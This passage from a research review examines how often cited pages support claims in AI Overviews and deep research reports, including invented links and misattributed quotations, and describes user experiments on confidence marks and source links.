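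Even the best signal wasn't good enough to mark claims for readers. If missing a memory-based claim is $c$ times as bad as wrongly flagging a sourced one, flags do more good than harm only when

$$\text{share of flags that are right} > \frac{1}{1+c}$$

If a miss is as bad as a false flag ($c$ = 1), more than half the flags must be right for flagging to help, and the best result was 45%. If a miss is three times as bad, a quarter is enough. Flagging then reduced the weighted error total by up to 32%, but three of the six models saw no reduction.

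The main difficulty is that the signal shows what a model can produce without documents, but not what it used for a given answer. One model could produce the original number without any documents for 220 of the claims, but when given altered passages, it followed them for 191 of those 220.

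## Whether the cited pages support the claims: AI Overviews and research reports

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had people check answers from four AI search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, against the pages the answers cited. On average, only 51.5% of the sentences were fully supported by their citations, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

Two newer kinds of product now bring cited answers to far more people. AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini model writes above ordinary search results, reach more than 2 billion people. Deep research agents are AI systems that run many searches by themselves and write a long report with citations. Researchers audited both in 2026, and the rate at which the cited pages supported the claims ranged from 7% to 89%.

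### 98,020 claims from AI Overviews

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google answered 13.7% of them with an overview, but 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers' software saved each overview and the text of the pages it cited, about eight per overview. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, then split the overviews into claims and compared each claim with all the pages its overview cited. It gave 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews one of five labels:

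| Label | Share | Claim in an overview | What the cited pages contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | The same statement |
| Vague | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 p.m. | That time for the 2025 ceremony, and the usual length of the show |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | *Good Grief*, Dan Levy's first feature film as director, is from 2024 | 2023 on one page, 2024 on another |
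| Incorrect | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon | A plan to loop around the Moon without entering orbit |
| Omitted | 7.0% | AXS sells tickets for Coachella 2026 | Other ticket sellers, but not AXS |

Xu and colleagues count the first two labels as support (89.0%) and the other three as failures (11.0%). The "vague" label is generous, because someone who opened the pages about the Oscars would not find a finishing time for 2026. If vague support didn't count, the failures would rise to 15.4%.

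To check the automatic judge, two people relabelled 100 of its verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with it on 98. All 60 of the failures they checked were real. The check is less informative about failures the judge missed, because it covered only 40 verdicts of "clear" or "vague", the labels that 89% of the claims received. One of the 20 "clear" verdicts was too generous. At that rate, more than 4,000 other "clear" claims would be mislabelled, though the right label for some might be "vague" rather than a failure.

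In a sample of 100 overviews, the splitting step also missed about one fact in six, so the judge never assessed them. The model extracted 1,379 claims, nearly all of them sound, but missed another 273 facts.

### Omissions, contradictions and conflicts

Omissions make up 63% of the failures, contradictions 24% and conflicts between sources 13%. A claim missing from the cited pages may well be true, since Gemini could have learned it in training or read it on a page it didn't cite. A contradiction is more serious because the overview misreports its own source, and a reader who sees only the overview can't tell.

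The failures are concentrated in some of the overviews. No claims failed in 42% of overviews. If each claim had an independent 11% chance of failing, only 22% of overviews with 13 claims, the average number, would be free of failures. In 205 overviews (2.7%), fewer than half the claims had support.

Some of the 11% failure rate comes from the method. The software did not read pages on Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, which account for 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every omitted or contradicted claim in the overviews that cite them, the rate would fall to 5.3%. That assumption is extreme, but those pages surely supported some of the claims. Timing also distorted the result. In the climate category, only 48% of claims had support, mainly because the overviews gave live forecasts and the weather pages had changed by the time the software saved them.

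The failure rate for these searches therefore seems likely to be between 5% and 11%, unless the judge missed many failures. Other searches could give different results, since about half of the trending searches were about sport.

### Medical overviews: support and accuracy

The figures for medical questions look far worse. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and got an overview for 96.4% of them. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test with grading criteria written by doctors for each question. A small model called HallOumi compared each statement with the pages cited for it. The pages supported 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could judge. For example, when a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of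 its cited pages recommended. A further fifth of all statements were factual but had no citation.

HallOumi was stricter than people. In a sample of 100 statements, people found support for 67, and HallOumi accepted 51 of those. It also accepted 3 of the 33 that people rejected. One can use these two rates to correct the overall figure:

$$\text{corrected share} = \frac{0.471 - \frac{3}{33}}{\frac{51}{67} - \frac{3}{33}} = 0.567$$

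With only 100 statements behind the correction, the real share could be anywhere from about 45% to 69%.

Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against the doctors' criteria. The overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. For 2,065 of the questions, the doctors had named at least one inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of the overviews for those questions contained such a claim.

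Neither better support nor better sources went with noticeably better answers. These are the correlations with the combined score for accuracy and completeness, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

| Feature of the overview | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Share of its statements that the cited pages support | 0.01 |
| Cited pages name their authors, references, dates and funding | −0.05 |
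| Cited pages come from a qualified author or institution and don't try to replace a doctor | 0.10 |

Overviews with no citations at all scored 40.4%, and those with citations 39.2%.

One possible explanation is that Gemini wrote much of each answer from what it learned in training and added sources afterwards, in which case citation quality would have little to do with answer quality. But the study would also have had difficulty detecting a relationship. Each overview's support score was rough, because HallOumi could judge only about four statements per cited overview and its judgments matched people's 81% of the time. Also, 89% of the lost accuracy points were for omissions, which the support score doesn't measure.

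Comparing individual claims gives a different result. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. An AI judge rated the factual accuracy of ChatGPT's claims out of 5. Claims supported by the adjacent citation averaged 3.47, while claims with no support in any page the search had returned averaged 2.84. Support does seem to be related to the accuracy of a particular claim, even if an overview's average support indicates little about the whole answer.

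Accuracy and support can move in opposite directions over time. The AI company Oumi tested AI Overviews on a standard set of factual questions for the *New York Times*. According to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*, the share of right answers rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026, by which time Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The Decoder reports that, among right answers, the share that their links didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. By these figures, answers that were both right and fully supported fell from 54% of the total to 40%.

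### Links that lead nowhere

A citation in a research report can fail because the page doesn't exist, is about something else, or is on the right subject but doesn't state the claim. A reader who clicks will notice a missing page at once, but has to read a page on the right subject to find that it doesn't state the claim.

In early 2025, some AI search tools often cited missing pages. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025) describes a test in which researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts that an ordinary Google search could trace within its first three results. Fortune (2025) reports that the tools were wrong more than 60% of the time. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity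 to 94% for Grok 3, according to Government Technology. Search Engine Land's *AI search engines often make up citations and answers* reports that more than half of the replies from Gemini and Grok 3 contained invented or broken links. Identifying an article from an excerpt is a different task from supporting a claim, so these error rates are weak evidence of how often cited pages support the claims attached to them.

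A dead link may once have worked. To separate dead pages from invented ones, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, looked up each failed link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had no copy from any date, they counted the link as invented. The method can wrongly count a real page that the archive never saved. These are some of their results, for systems that are now about a year old or more:

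| System | Links that fail | Links probably invented |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 5.4% | 5.4% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links more often than models that do a simple search (10.7% of links against 4.8%). That conclusion depends on Google's agent, which supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share of its links than six of the eight search models did, and most of its dead links led to real pages that had since disappeared.

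Invented links are also easy to remove. Rao and colleagues wrote a short program that tests whether a link works, and let three models use it to correct their citations. Failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the same program but kept proposing links the program had flagged. Amani and colleagues, whose tests included models released between February and May 2026, found that 1% to 2% of cited links were invented.

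### Pages that don't state the claim

A working link can still lead to the wrong page. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models a search tool and 130 research questions, then tested every citation in the resulting reports in three ways. Software checked whether the link opened. A language model judged whether the page was on the same subject as the sentence, and whether it supported the facts in it. Here are five of the models:

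| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

The last column, which Onweller and colleagues call factual accuracy, measures whether the cited pages support the claims, not whether the claims are true. The first two columns measure things that can mislead a reader. Someone who opens a few links and sees relevant pages could easily conclude that the report is well sourced, when the pages may support only half of what it attributes to them.

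### More searching, weaker support

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as web searches, two of the models could make for each report. The share of citations whose page supported the facts fell as the limit rose:

| Tool calls allowed | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 46% | 43% | 38% | 36% | 37% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 74% | 69% | 61% | 62% | 59% | 58% |

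At every limit, at least 92% of the links worked and at least 92% of the pages were on topic. The models kept finding suitable pages but matched them to facts less and less accurately. Onweller and colleagues suggest that a model with more material to combine is more likely to cite one page for a fact that came from another.

The scoring method may account for part of the fall. The software applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. It also scores each pairing of a sentence and a page separately, so a sentence that draws on three pages can fail three times even if the pages together support all of it. More searching probably produces more sentences that draw on several pages. The starting figures are also uncertain, because a report based on two tool calls has few citations to test.

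The experiment is a good reason not to treat a long list of sources as a sign of quality. It doesn't show that an agent should search less, because a report based on two searches could have well-supported sentences and still leave out most of the subject.

### Tracing an error to one step

Many deep research agents consist of several language-model components that pass notes to one another. In a common design, searchers condense web pages, researchers combine the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator writes the final report. Any of these steps can introduce an error.

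*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) introduces software that traces an unsupported sentence in the final report back to the component where the error began. The software first compares the sentence with the material the orchestrator received. If the sentence matches that material and carries the right citations, the software goes back one component and repeats the comparison.

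It sorts errors into four types. In an invented example, an orchestrator receives three notes: Mary Anning came from Lyme Regis [page 1], she uncovered a plesiosaur in 1823 [page 2], and she had a dog named Tray [no source].

| Error | Sentence in the final report |
|---|---|
| Invention | "Anning uncovered a plesiosaur in 1828 [page 2]." |
| Use of a note without a source | "Anning had a dog named Tray [page 1]." |
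| No citation | "Anning uncovered a plesiosaur in 1823." |
| Incomplete citation | "Anning, from Lyme Regis, uncovered a plesiosaur in 1823 [page 2]." |

Only the first sentence misstates the notes. The other three are faithful to them, but a reader couldn't fully confirm them from the citations.

Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to three leading open-source systems. Citation recall, counted in sentences, was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The orchestrator caused 85% of the errors in AI-Q's reports, 53% in MS-Agent's and all of them in TrajectoryKit's.

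These low scores have different causes. Only about 11% of the errors in MS-Agent's reports were inventions, and some of the rest arose because the reports cited the system's internal notes instead of web pages. In TrajectoryKit, which uses a smaller model throughout, 95% of the errors were inventions, often a precise statistic attached to a real source that didn't contain it. A developer could fix many of MS-Agent's citations without changing the text, but would have to change the content of TrajectoryKit's reports.

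Components that condensed one page at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of cases. AI-Q's searcher, which summarised several pages together, made mistakes in 62% of its sentences, and its researcher in 71%. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave AI-Q's orchestrator the original excerpts instead of the researchers' notes. Separately, they added an instruction not to use information without a citation. On a larger set of 50 questions, each change raised recall from about 65% to 70%. The standard error of each figure is about four points, so the gain could be partly chance. Precision rose from 88% to 94% with the excerpts and to 91% with the instruction.

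### Why the audits can't be ranked against each other

The sentence "Mary Anning uncovered a plesiosaur in 1823 and a pterosaur in 1828" might cite two pages, each describing one of the finds. Xu and colleagues' method would split the sentence into two claims, find support for both and score it 100%. Liu and colleagues would count it as one sentence that the two pages support together, and would also score it 100%. Onweller and colleagues' method would test the whole sentence against each page separately and could score it 0%, because neither page describes both finds.

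| Audit | Unit | Judge | Pages that count | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Sentence | People | Those cited in the sentence | 51.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | Claim | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | All those the overview cites | 89.0% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Statement with a citation | HallOumi | Those cited for the statement | 47.1% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Pair of sentence and page | A language model | One page at a time | 24% to 77% |
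| Hirsch and colleagues | Sentence that needs a citation | GPT-5 mini | Those matched to the sentence | 7.1% to 58.7% |

Health questions show how much the method matters. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of the health claims in AI Overviews, the best result of any topic. Six months later, Agnoli and colleagues found support for about half of the medical statements they could judge. Google may have changed the product in between, and the HealthBench questions were longer and harder than trending searches. But Agnoli and colleagues also used a stricter judge and accepted only the pages cited for each statement. That restriction could have a large effect. In Amani and colleagues' study of chatbots, the citation right after a claim supported it only 30% to 46% of the time, and a different citation in the same answer supported many of the other claims.

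The same result can look good or bad depending on whether a study counts individual claims or whole answers. In the overviews Xu and colleagues studied, 89% of the claims had support, but 58% of the overviews contained at least one claim that didn't. That is close to Oumi's finding that 56% of right answers lacked full support. Reports of "11% unsupported" and "more than half unsupported" could therefore describe much the same performance.

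The studies also differ in how they handled pages that software couldn't open. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as omitted if its only support was on a social media page they hadn't read. Agnoli and colleagues set aside statements that an unreadable page might have supported. Onweller and colleagues counted a blocked page as a failed link. Hirsch and colleagues avoided the problem by using the copies the agents had read. This is the fairest way to test the agent, but not to test what a reader will find.

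Comparing models within one audit is safer, as with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 in Onweller and colleagues' results. Even then, scoring each pair of claim and citation separately could penalise a model that puts several citations on one sentence.

### When the cited page is wrong, or written by AI

All these audits check claims against the cited page, so a claim copied from a mistaken page passes. Two studies of the quality of the pages cited in AI Overviews reached different results, mostly because they compared those pages with different sets of search results. Xu and colleagues found that the cited sites had higher credibility ratings than the other results on the first page. Agnoli and colleagues compared cited health pages with only the top five ordinary results and found that the cited pages scored slightly lower, with more commercial publishers such as WebMD and fewer academic and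 government sites. When Xu and colleagues also used only the top five results, the cited sites had very slightly lower ratings.

Some cited pages are AI-generated. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Of the 19,154 cited pages they could read, Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classified about 16% as AI-generated. The share of all cited pages classified this way, counting unreadable pages in the total, was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

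The true shares may be higher, because Pangram missed about 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written news, while wrongly flagging none of 200 human-written texts. It may do worse on other kinds of page, and Allaham and Diakopoulos could not confirm who wrote the pages it flagged.

An AI-written page isn't necessarily wrong, and Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether the pages they found were accurate. But such a page can look like independent confirmation when it isn't. If one model writes a web page that wrongly credits Mary Anning with finding the ichthyosaur's skull, and another model makes the same mistake and cites that page, a reader who follows the link will find the claim stated clearly.

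### Different sources on the next try

The same question can also bring up different sources each time. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026), of the company IQRush, sent sets of 200 questions about bird feeders, running gear and multivitamins to Perplexity, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Gemini. Sielinski repeated the questions daily for nine days and also at ten-minute intervals. The cited sites varied considerably between rounds, although the pages themselves had mostly stayed the same.

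In one round of questions about running gear, SearchGPT gave Tom's Guide about 9.5% of its citations and Runner's World about 6%. The plausible ranges overlapped (5.5% to 12.5% and 4% to 8%), so 200 answers weren't enough to tell which site it cites more. Whether Google shows an overview can also vary. Sielinski cites work by Hu and colleagues that found inconsistent results for 33% of searches.

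Someone who repeats a question to find a source again may therefore get a different list. These chance differences mostly average out over the thousands of overviews in Xu and colleagues' audit. They matter more in small comparisons, such as Hirsch and colleagues' recall figures, which come from 20 questions per system.

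## Readers given confidence marks: an experiment with medical questions

Audits of scores and citations measure how often they are right, not what readers do with them. Experiments with readers have given mixed results. Colours helped car buyers but not programmers, and first-person hedges helped people with medical questions. Villavicencio and colleagues used the same medical answers throughout to compare a single score for a whole answer with scores for its parts, which none of those three experiments did.

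The researchers recruited 275 people in the United States, excluded 83 who failed screening or attention checks, and divided the remaining 192 into four equal groups. Nearly all had a university degree, and none worked in medicine. Each person answered eight hard yes-or-no questions with the help of an AI answer, a list of sources and a built-in Google search.

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had written the answers in advance, so every group read the same text. Four of the eight answers were wrong. In one, the model wrote that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug spironolactone for acne, which it has not. The model repeated the mistake in several ways over two paragraphs, although the sources it listed included "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne", a title that implies the opposite.

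One group saw the answers without marks. The other three saw scores for uncertainty, so a higher number meant more doubt:

| Display | Where the score came from | What readers saw |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | GPT-4o mini stated a percentage for its answer | A red bar with a label such as "Uncertainty: 87.0%" |
| Each step | GPT-4o mini stated a percentage for the main claim and for each argument for or against it, and software adjusted the figures | A diagram that linked the main claim to its arguments, with a percentage on each |
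| Each word | Token probabilities | Red shading, darker for less probable words, with the exact figure when the reader pointed at a word |

Readers who saw shaded words could also move a slider to choose how uncertain a word had to be before it turned red.

### More agreement, less checking, no gain in accuracy

These are the estimated averages for each group. Villavicencio and colleagues give no figures for link clicks and searches in two of the groups, but report that neither differed significantly from the group without marks.

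| | No marks | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Final answer was right | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Opened a link | 55.7% | – | 31.8% | – |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | – | 24.7% | – |
| Reported relying on the AI's answer | 67.5% | 64.7% | 74.3% | 63.5% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.58 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 3.62 |
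| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

Shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step made people check less and report relying on the AI more, but didn't make them agree with it more. Both the step scores and the whole-answer score lowered people's confidence in their own answers. All these differences were statistically significant, but none of the differences in accuracy were.

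The paper also compares right and wrong AI answers within each group, but the figures in its text and its table don't match. The averages above allow a rough check. Let $A$ be the share of final answers that matched the AI's and $C$ the share that were right. Because half the AI's answers were wrong and each question had only two possible answers,

$$\text{agreement when the AI was right} = A + C - 0.5$$

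$$\text{agreement when the AI was wrong} = A - C + 0.5$$

| The AI's answer | No marks | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 83% | 77% | 82% | 88% |
| Wrong | 52% | 54% | 52% | 58% |

Word shading seems to have raised agreement by about five points when the AI was right and about six when it was wrong. It reduced underreliance about as much as it increased overreliance, so accuracy hardly changed. With a model that is usually right, the same shift would raise accuracy, but so would any change that made people agree more, even if it gave them no information about which answers to doubt.

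The evidence for the increase in agreement is not very strong. The plausible ranges for agreement overlap (68.2% to 77.8% with shaded words and 62.6% to 72.2% without marks). The researchers also compared three displays with plain text on ten measures, and in 30 comparisons, one or two would usually look significant by chance. The accuracy result is uncertain too, because each group gave only 384 answers and the study could easily have missed a real gain or loss of five points.

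Checking fell further with step scores, in both link clicks and searches. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a way of checking the answer, so they felt less need to look elsewhere. In the closing survey, twelve people in the step-score group explained why they hadn't verified the answers, compared with five who saw whole-answer scores and four who saw shaded words. But the diagram also gave people more to read, which may have left them with less patience for links. Skipping the checks did little harm to their accuracy, perhaps because the checks weren't much use. Some participants reported links that were broken or irrelevant.

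### A useful score that did not help

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the marks may not have improved accuracy because language models' scores are often overconfident or because the questions were hard. Overconfidence is a poor explanation for why the whole-answer scores didn't help. The four wrong answers showed uncertainty of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, while three of the right ones showed 52%, 21% and 7%. If each wrong answer is paired with each of these right ones, the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty in 11 of the 12 pairs, an AUROC of 0.92.

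GPT-4o mini's scores gave readers in this experiment a useful signal, though seven answers are far too few to judge the scores in general. Someone who rejected every answer with uncertainty above 50% would have been right on five of those seven questions, or 71%. The group that saw the scores was right 61.7% of the time across all eight questions.

Perhaps people didn't take the numbers literally. If a model answers "no" to a yes-or-no question with 87% uncertainty, "yes" is more likely to be right. But a reader could easily take the figure as advice to research the question, and several did. One participant wrote that at around 50%, "I had to really dig". Others complained that they didn't know where the numbers came from.

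Careful searching doesn't always lead to the right answer on hard medical questions. One participant reported searching the web carefully and being very confident in the results, but answered only half the questions correctly.

### How unshaded text can reassure

The shading used different scores from the red bar, and those scores were probably less reliable. Once GPT-4o mini had written that spironolactone is FDA-approved, later mentions of approval fitted the preceding text, so they would tend to have high token probabilities. The shading would then mostly mark choices of wording, as it did for the programmers, and leave the central claim unmarked each time the answer repeated it.

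Whether that reader should feel reassured depends on how many errors the shading catches. Let $\pi$ be the share of claims that are false, $r$ the share of false claims that get a mark, and $f$ the share of true claims that get one. Then

$$\Pr(\text{true} \mid \text{unmarked}) = \frac{(1-\pi)(1-f)}{(1-\pi)(1-f) + \pi(1-r)}$$

Suppose a reader expects 20% of claims to be false and believes that the shading marks 70% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. By this formula, the reader should be 92% sure of an unmarked claim. If the shading really marks only 10% of each, unmarked claims are still right 80% of the time, so the reader's extra confidence is unjustified. Good marks also make unmarked text more believable, but with justification.

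News readers can take the absence of a warning as a sign that a headline is accurate. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 24 headlines, half of them false. For some participants, six of the twelve false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". The warnings made those six seem somewhat less accurate, but the headlines without warnings seemed more accurate than they did to people who saw no warnings at all. The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which 1,568 people decided which headlines they would share. When the researchers also marked verified headlines "TRUE", the effect disappeared and even reversed slightly, because readers could tell an unchecked headline from a verified one.

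Colouring every phrase, the design that most people preferred in Do and colleagues' experiments, removes the same ambiguity in an AI answer. But if the scores are poor, an error that would have been unmarked is coloured green. David Rand, one of the headline researchers, told MIT News that fact-checkers can't keep up with the flow of misinformation, so many false stories never get a warning. Software, by contrast, can score every word of an answer, and according to the display's legend, unshaded words have low uncertainty. Readers are right to think that the software has scored the text, but they may expect too much of the scores.

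Highlights that don't mark confidence can also reassure readers. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models colour the facts that an answer took from the question, so that readers could match the two. People checked answers in 47 seconds instead of 62 and became better at recognising correct ones, but the highlights also tended to make them think wrong answers were right.

Reassurance is therefore a plausible explanation for the higher agreement with shaded words, and Villavicencio and colleagues favour it. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they didn't record which words people noticed or whether an unshaded claim persuaded anyone. In the comments they collected, some people found the shading a helpful guide to what needed checking, while others called it "visual noise".

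### What a fair test would need

Villavicencio and colleagues attribute their results to how finely each display divides up the uncertainty. But the displays also differed in their appearance and the source of their scores. Shading individual words may have raised agreement because it divided the uncertainty more finely, because token probabilities didn't reveal the errors, or because light shading looks less alarming than a long red bar.

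The researchers defend this choice by arguing that, in practice, each level of detail needs its own method and display. They also compared the displays side by side to remove obvious conflicts, such as a low score for the whole answer beside high scores for every step. The experiment is therefore a reasonable comparison of three products as a developer might build them, but it can't isolate the effect of the level of detail.

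A fairer test would start with a score for each claim and combine those scores to get one for each sentence and one for the whole answer. All three levels would use the same colours. Some groups would get accurate scores, based on human labels, and others would get the same scores shuffled at random. Comparing the three levels would show how the level of detail affects readers. Comparing accurate with shuffled scores would show whether readers use the information or just react to the colour.

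It would also need about 180 people per group, each answering eight questions, to reliably detect a five-point difference in accuracy. That is nearly four times as many people as in this study. A group without AI would help too, because people in Kim and colleagues' similar experiment did better without an AI answer than with a plain AI answer.

The answers should come from a current model and include errors at a realistic rate. The experiment used GPT-4o mini, which is more than two years old, and the researchers chose equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Readers who see one error in fifty claims will probably learn to treat the marks differently from readers who see one in every two answers.

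### A ranked list of passages to check

Readers who see only a confidence mark must still decide which passage to check first, what might be wrong with it and how to find out. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps with all three. It lists the doubtful passages in a long answer, starting with the most doubtful. Clicking a passage opens a card that explains what may be wrong, what evidence would settle it and what to do next, such as searching the web or asking another model.

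The tool works on answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. It picks out words, sentences and longer passages, and scores each on six measurements, including its length and the probability of its least likely token. Mei and colleagues weighted the measurements using thousands of passages that GPT-5.4 had labelled with the help of web searches. The tool also looks for statements that conflict with each other. One reader had noticed such a conflict in an earlier answer, which said that people observed an astronomical object in 1054 but that it was "first detected" in 1968.

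Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 tried U-Lens. They had to prepare an AI answer for a teammate and could check only five passages, which they mostly did with Wikipedia or another model. Each person did this once with U-Lens and once with a simpler display that used the same scoring method to label every sentence as having low, medium or high support.

| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the task, in minutes | 28.8 | 22.3 |
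| Checks spent on passages without errors, out of 5 | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Share of inspected passages that contained errors | 50% | 92% |
| Right judgements about the checked passages | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 5.56 | 3.94 |

Readers wasted far fewer checks, but it is less certain that they judged the passages better, because the difference in judgements was the only one that was not statistically significant. Even with U-Lens, which almost always led them to a real error, more than a quarter of their final judgements were wrong.

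The 92% is surprisingly high. On test data the scores had an AUROC of only 0.73, and about 19% of the passages were false. If the scores for true and false passages follow bell curves, only about half of the top-ranked tenth should contain errors. Some of the gap may arise because Mei and colleagues picked answers with a moderate number of errors. The cards may also have helped readers skip listed passages that looked sound.

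The experiment also does not show how much the ranking itself contributed. Unlike the simpler display, U-Lens also marked smaller passages, explained each concern and suggested what to do. The simpler display's scores were also weaker, with an AUROC of 0.65 for whole sentences. In interviews, 16 of the 18 participants reported using the list, scores or highlights to decide where to look first. They followed the main suggested action in only 43 of 90 checks, so the list seems to have guided them more than the advice did.

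A ranking suits this kind of work because it needs only good discrimination, not calibrated percentages. But a short list discourages people from reading the rest of the text. One participant admitted to not reading the unmarked parts very carefully, and another said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". A third instead spent extra time looking for problems the tool had missed.

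These comments are the most direct evidence in any of these studies that people neglect unmarked text in AI answers, though only a few people made them. Mei and colleagues counted wasted checks but didn't report how many errors remained elsewhere in the answers, so the harm from that neglect is unknown.

### Underlining doubtful quotations in climate scripts

Confidence marks can also show how closely a quotation matches its source, which is much easier to test than whether a claim is true. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, built a writing assistant that answers questions from 162 documents about climate storytelling and includes quotations from them. Software compares each quotation with its source and underlines it in green if the two match closely, yellow if they match in part, and red if they share only scattered keywords.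 Clicking the quotation opens the document at that passage.

Twenty-six people who work in film, journalism, games and similar fields developed story ideas for 20 minutes with this version and 20 minutes with one that had only numbered links to the documents. With the underlines, their trust in the system rose from 4.58 to 5.11 out of 7, a statistically significant difference.

Readers who saw the underlines also pointed at citations more often, 21.4 times on average instead of 3.5. The increase came entirely from the underlines, which the other version didn't have and which accounted for about 95% of the 21.4. They pointed at the ordinary numbered links only about once per reader, less than in the other version. They opened documents 2.6 times instead of 1.8, which could be chance, although the increase in visits of under 30 seconds was statistically significant.

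The colours seem to have directed attention. Among the 18 people who pointed at both red and green underlines, each red one got 3.2 looks on average and each green one 0.9. Most of the warnings were justified. Of the assistant's 1,340 quotations, 84 had yellow or red underlines. The researchers checked those 84 and found that 37 were invented, 36 came from somewhere other than the cited source, 6 were paraphrases and 5 were false alarms.

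The warnings were right 94% of the time, although only about 6% of the quotations had one. Detectors that estimate whether a claim is true raise mostly false alarms when errors are that rare. Comparing a quotation with a document is much simpler, and software can do it almost perfectly when the wording is exact.

However, a green underline means only that the words appear in the source. One participant found the assistant's answers about hydrogen misleading and factually wrong. Another noticed outdated sources, and quotations from such sources could still be underlined in green. A third said they trusted the system more when they saw a score of 100%.

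Xu, Zhao and colleagues didn't measure whether people noticed the invented quotations or kept them out of their scripts. The version with underlines also had a three-dimensional map of the documents and quotations that people could click to jump straight to the right passage. Only six people used the map, so it probably mattered little, but the study didn't separate the effect of the colours from that of the clickable quotations.

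## Readers given source links: who clicks and what it changes

Readers can take in a confidence mark at a glance, but to check a claim through a source link they have to open the page and compare it with the claim, which few do. Links still affect what readers believe, partly because an answer with links looks better supported even when nobody opens them.

### Right and wrong answers, with and without links

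In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested source links with 308 adults in the United States. Some of the same researchers had run the experiment with hedged medical answers. Each participant answered eight two-choice questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil.

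For each question, participants saw a reply from "Theta", a made-up AI system that was wrong half the time. Some replies gave only the answer. Others added a one-paragraph explanation, three links, or both. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search elsewhere.

| | Answer alone | With explanation | With links | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer, and so were right | 67% | 78% | 73% | 80% |
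| Accepted a wrong answer | 78% | 83% | 68% | 77% |
| Were right although the AI was wrong | 22% | 17% | 32% | 23% |
| Were right overall | 45% | 48% | 53% | 52% |
| Confidence in own answer when the AI was right (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
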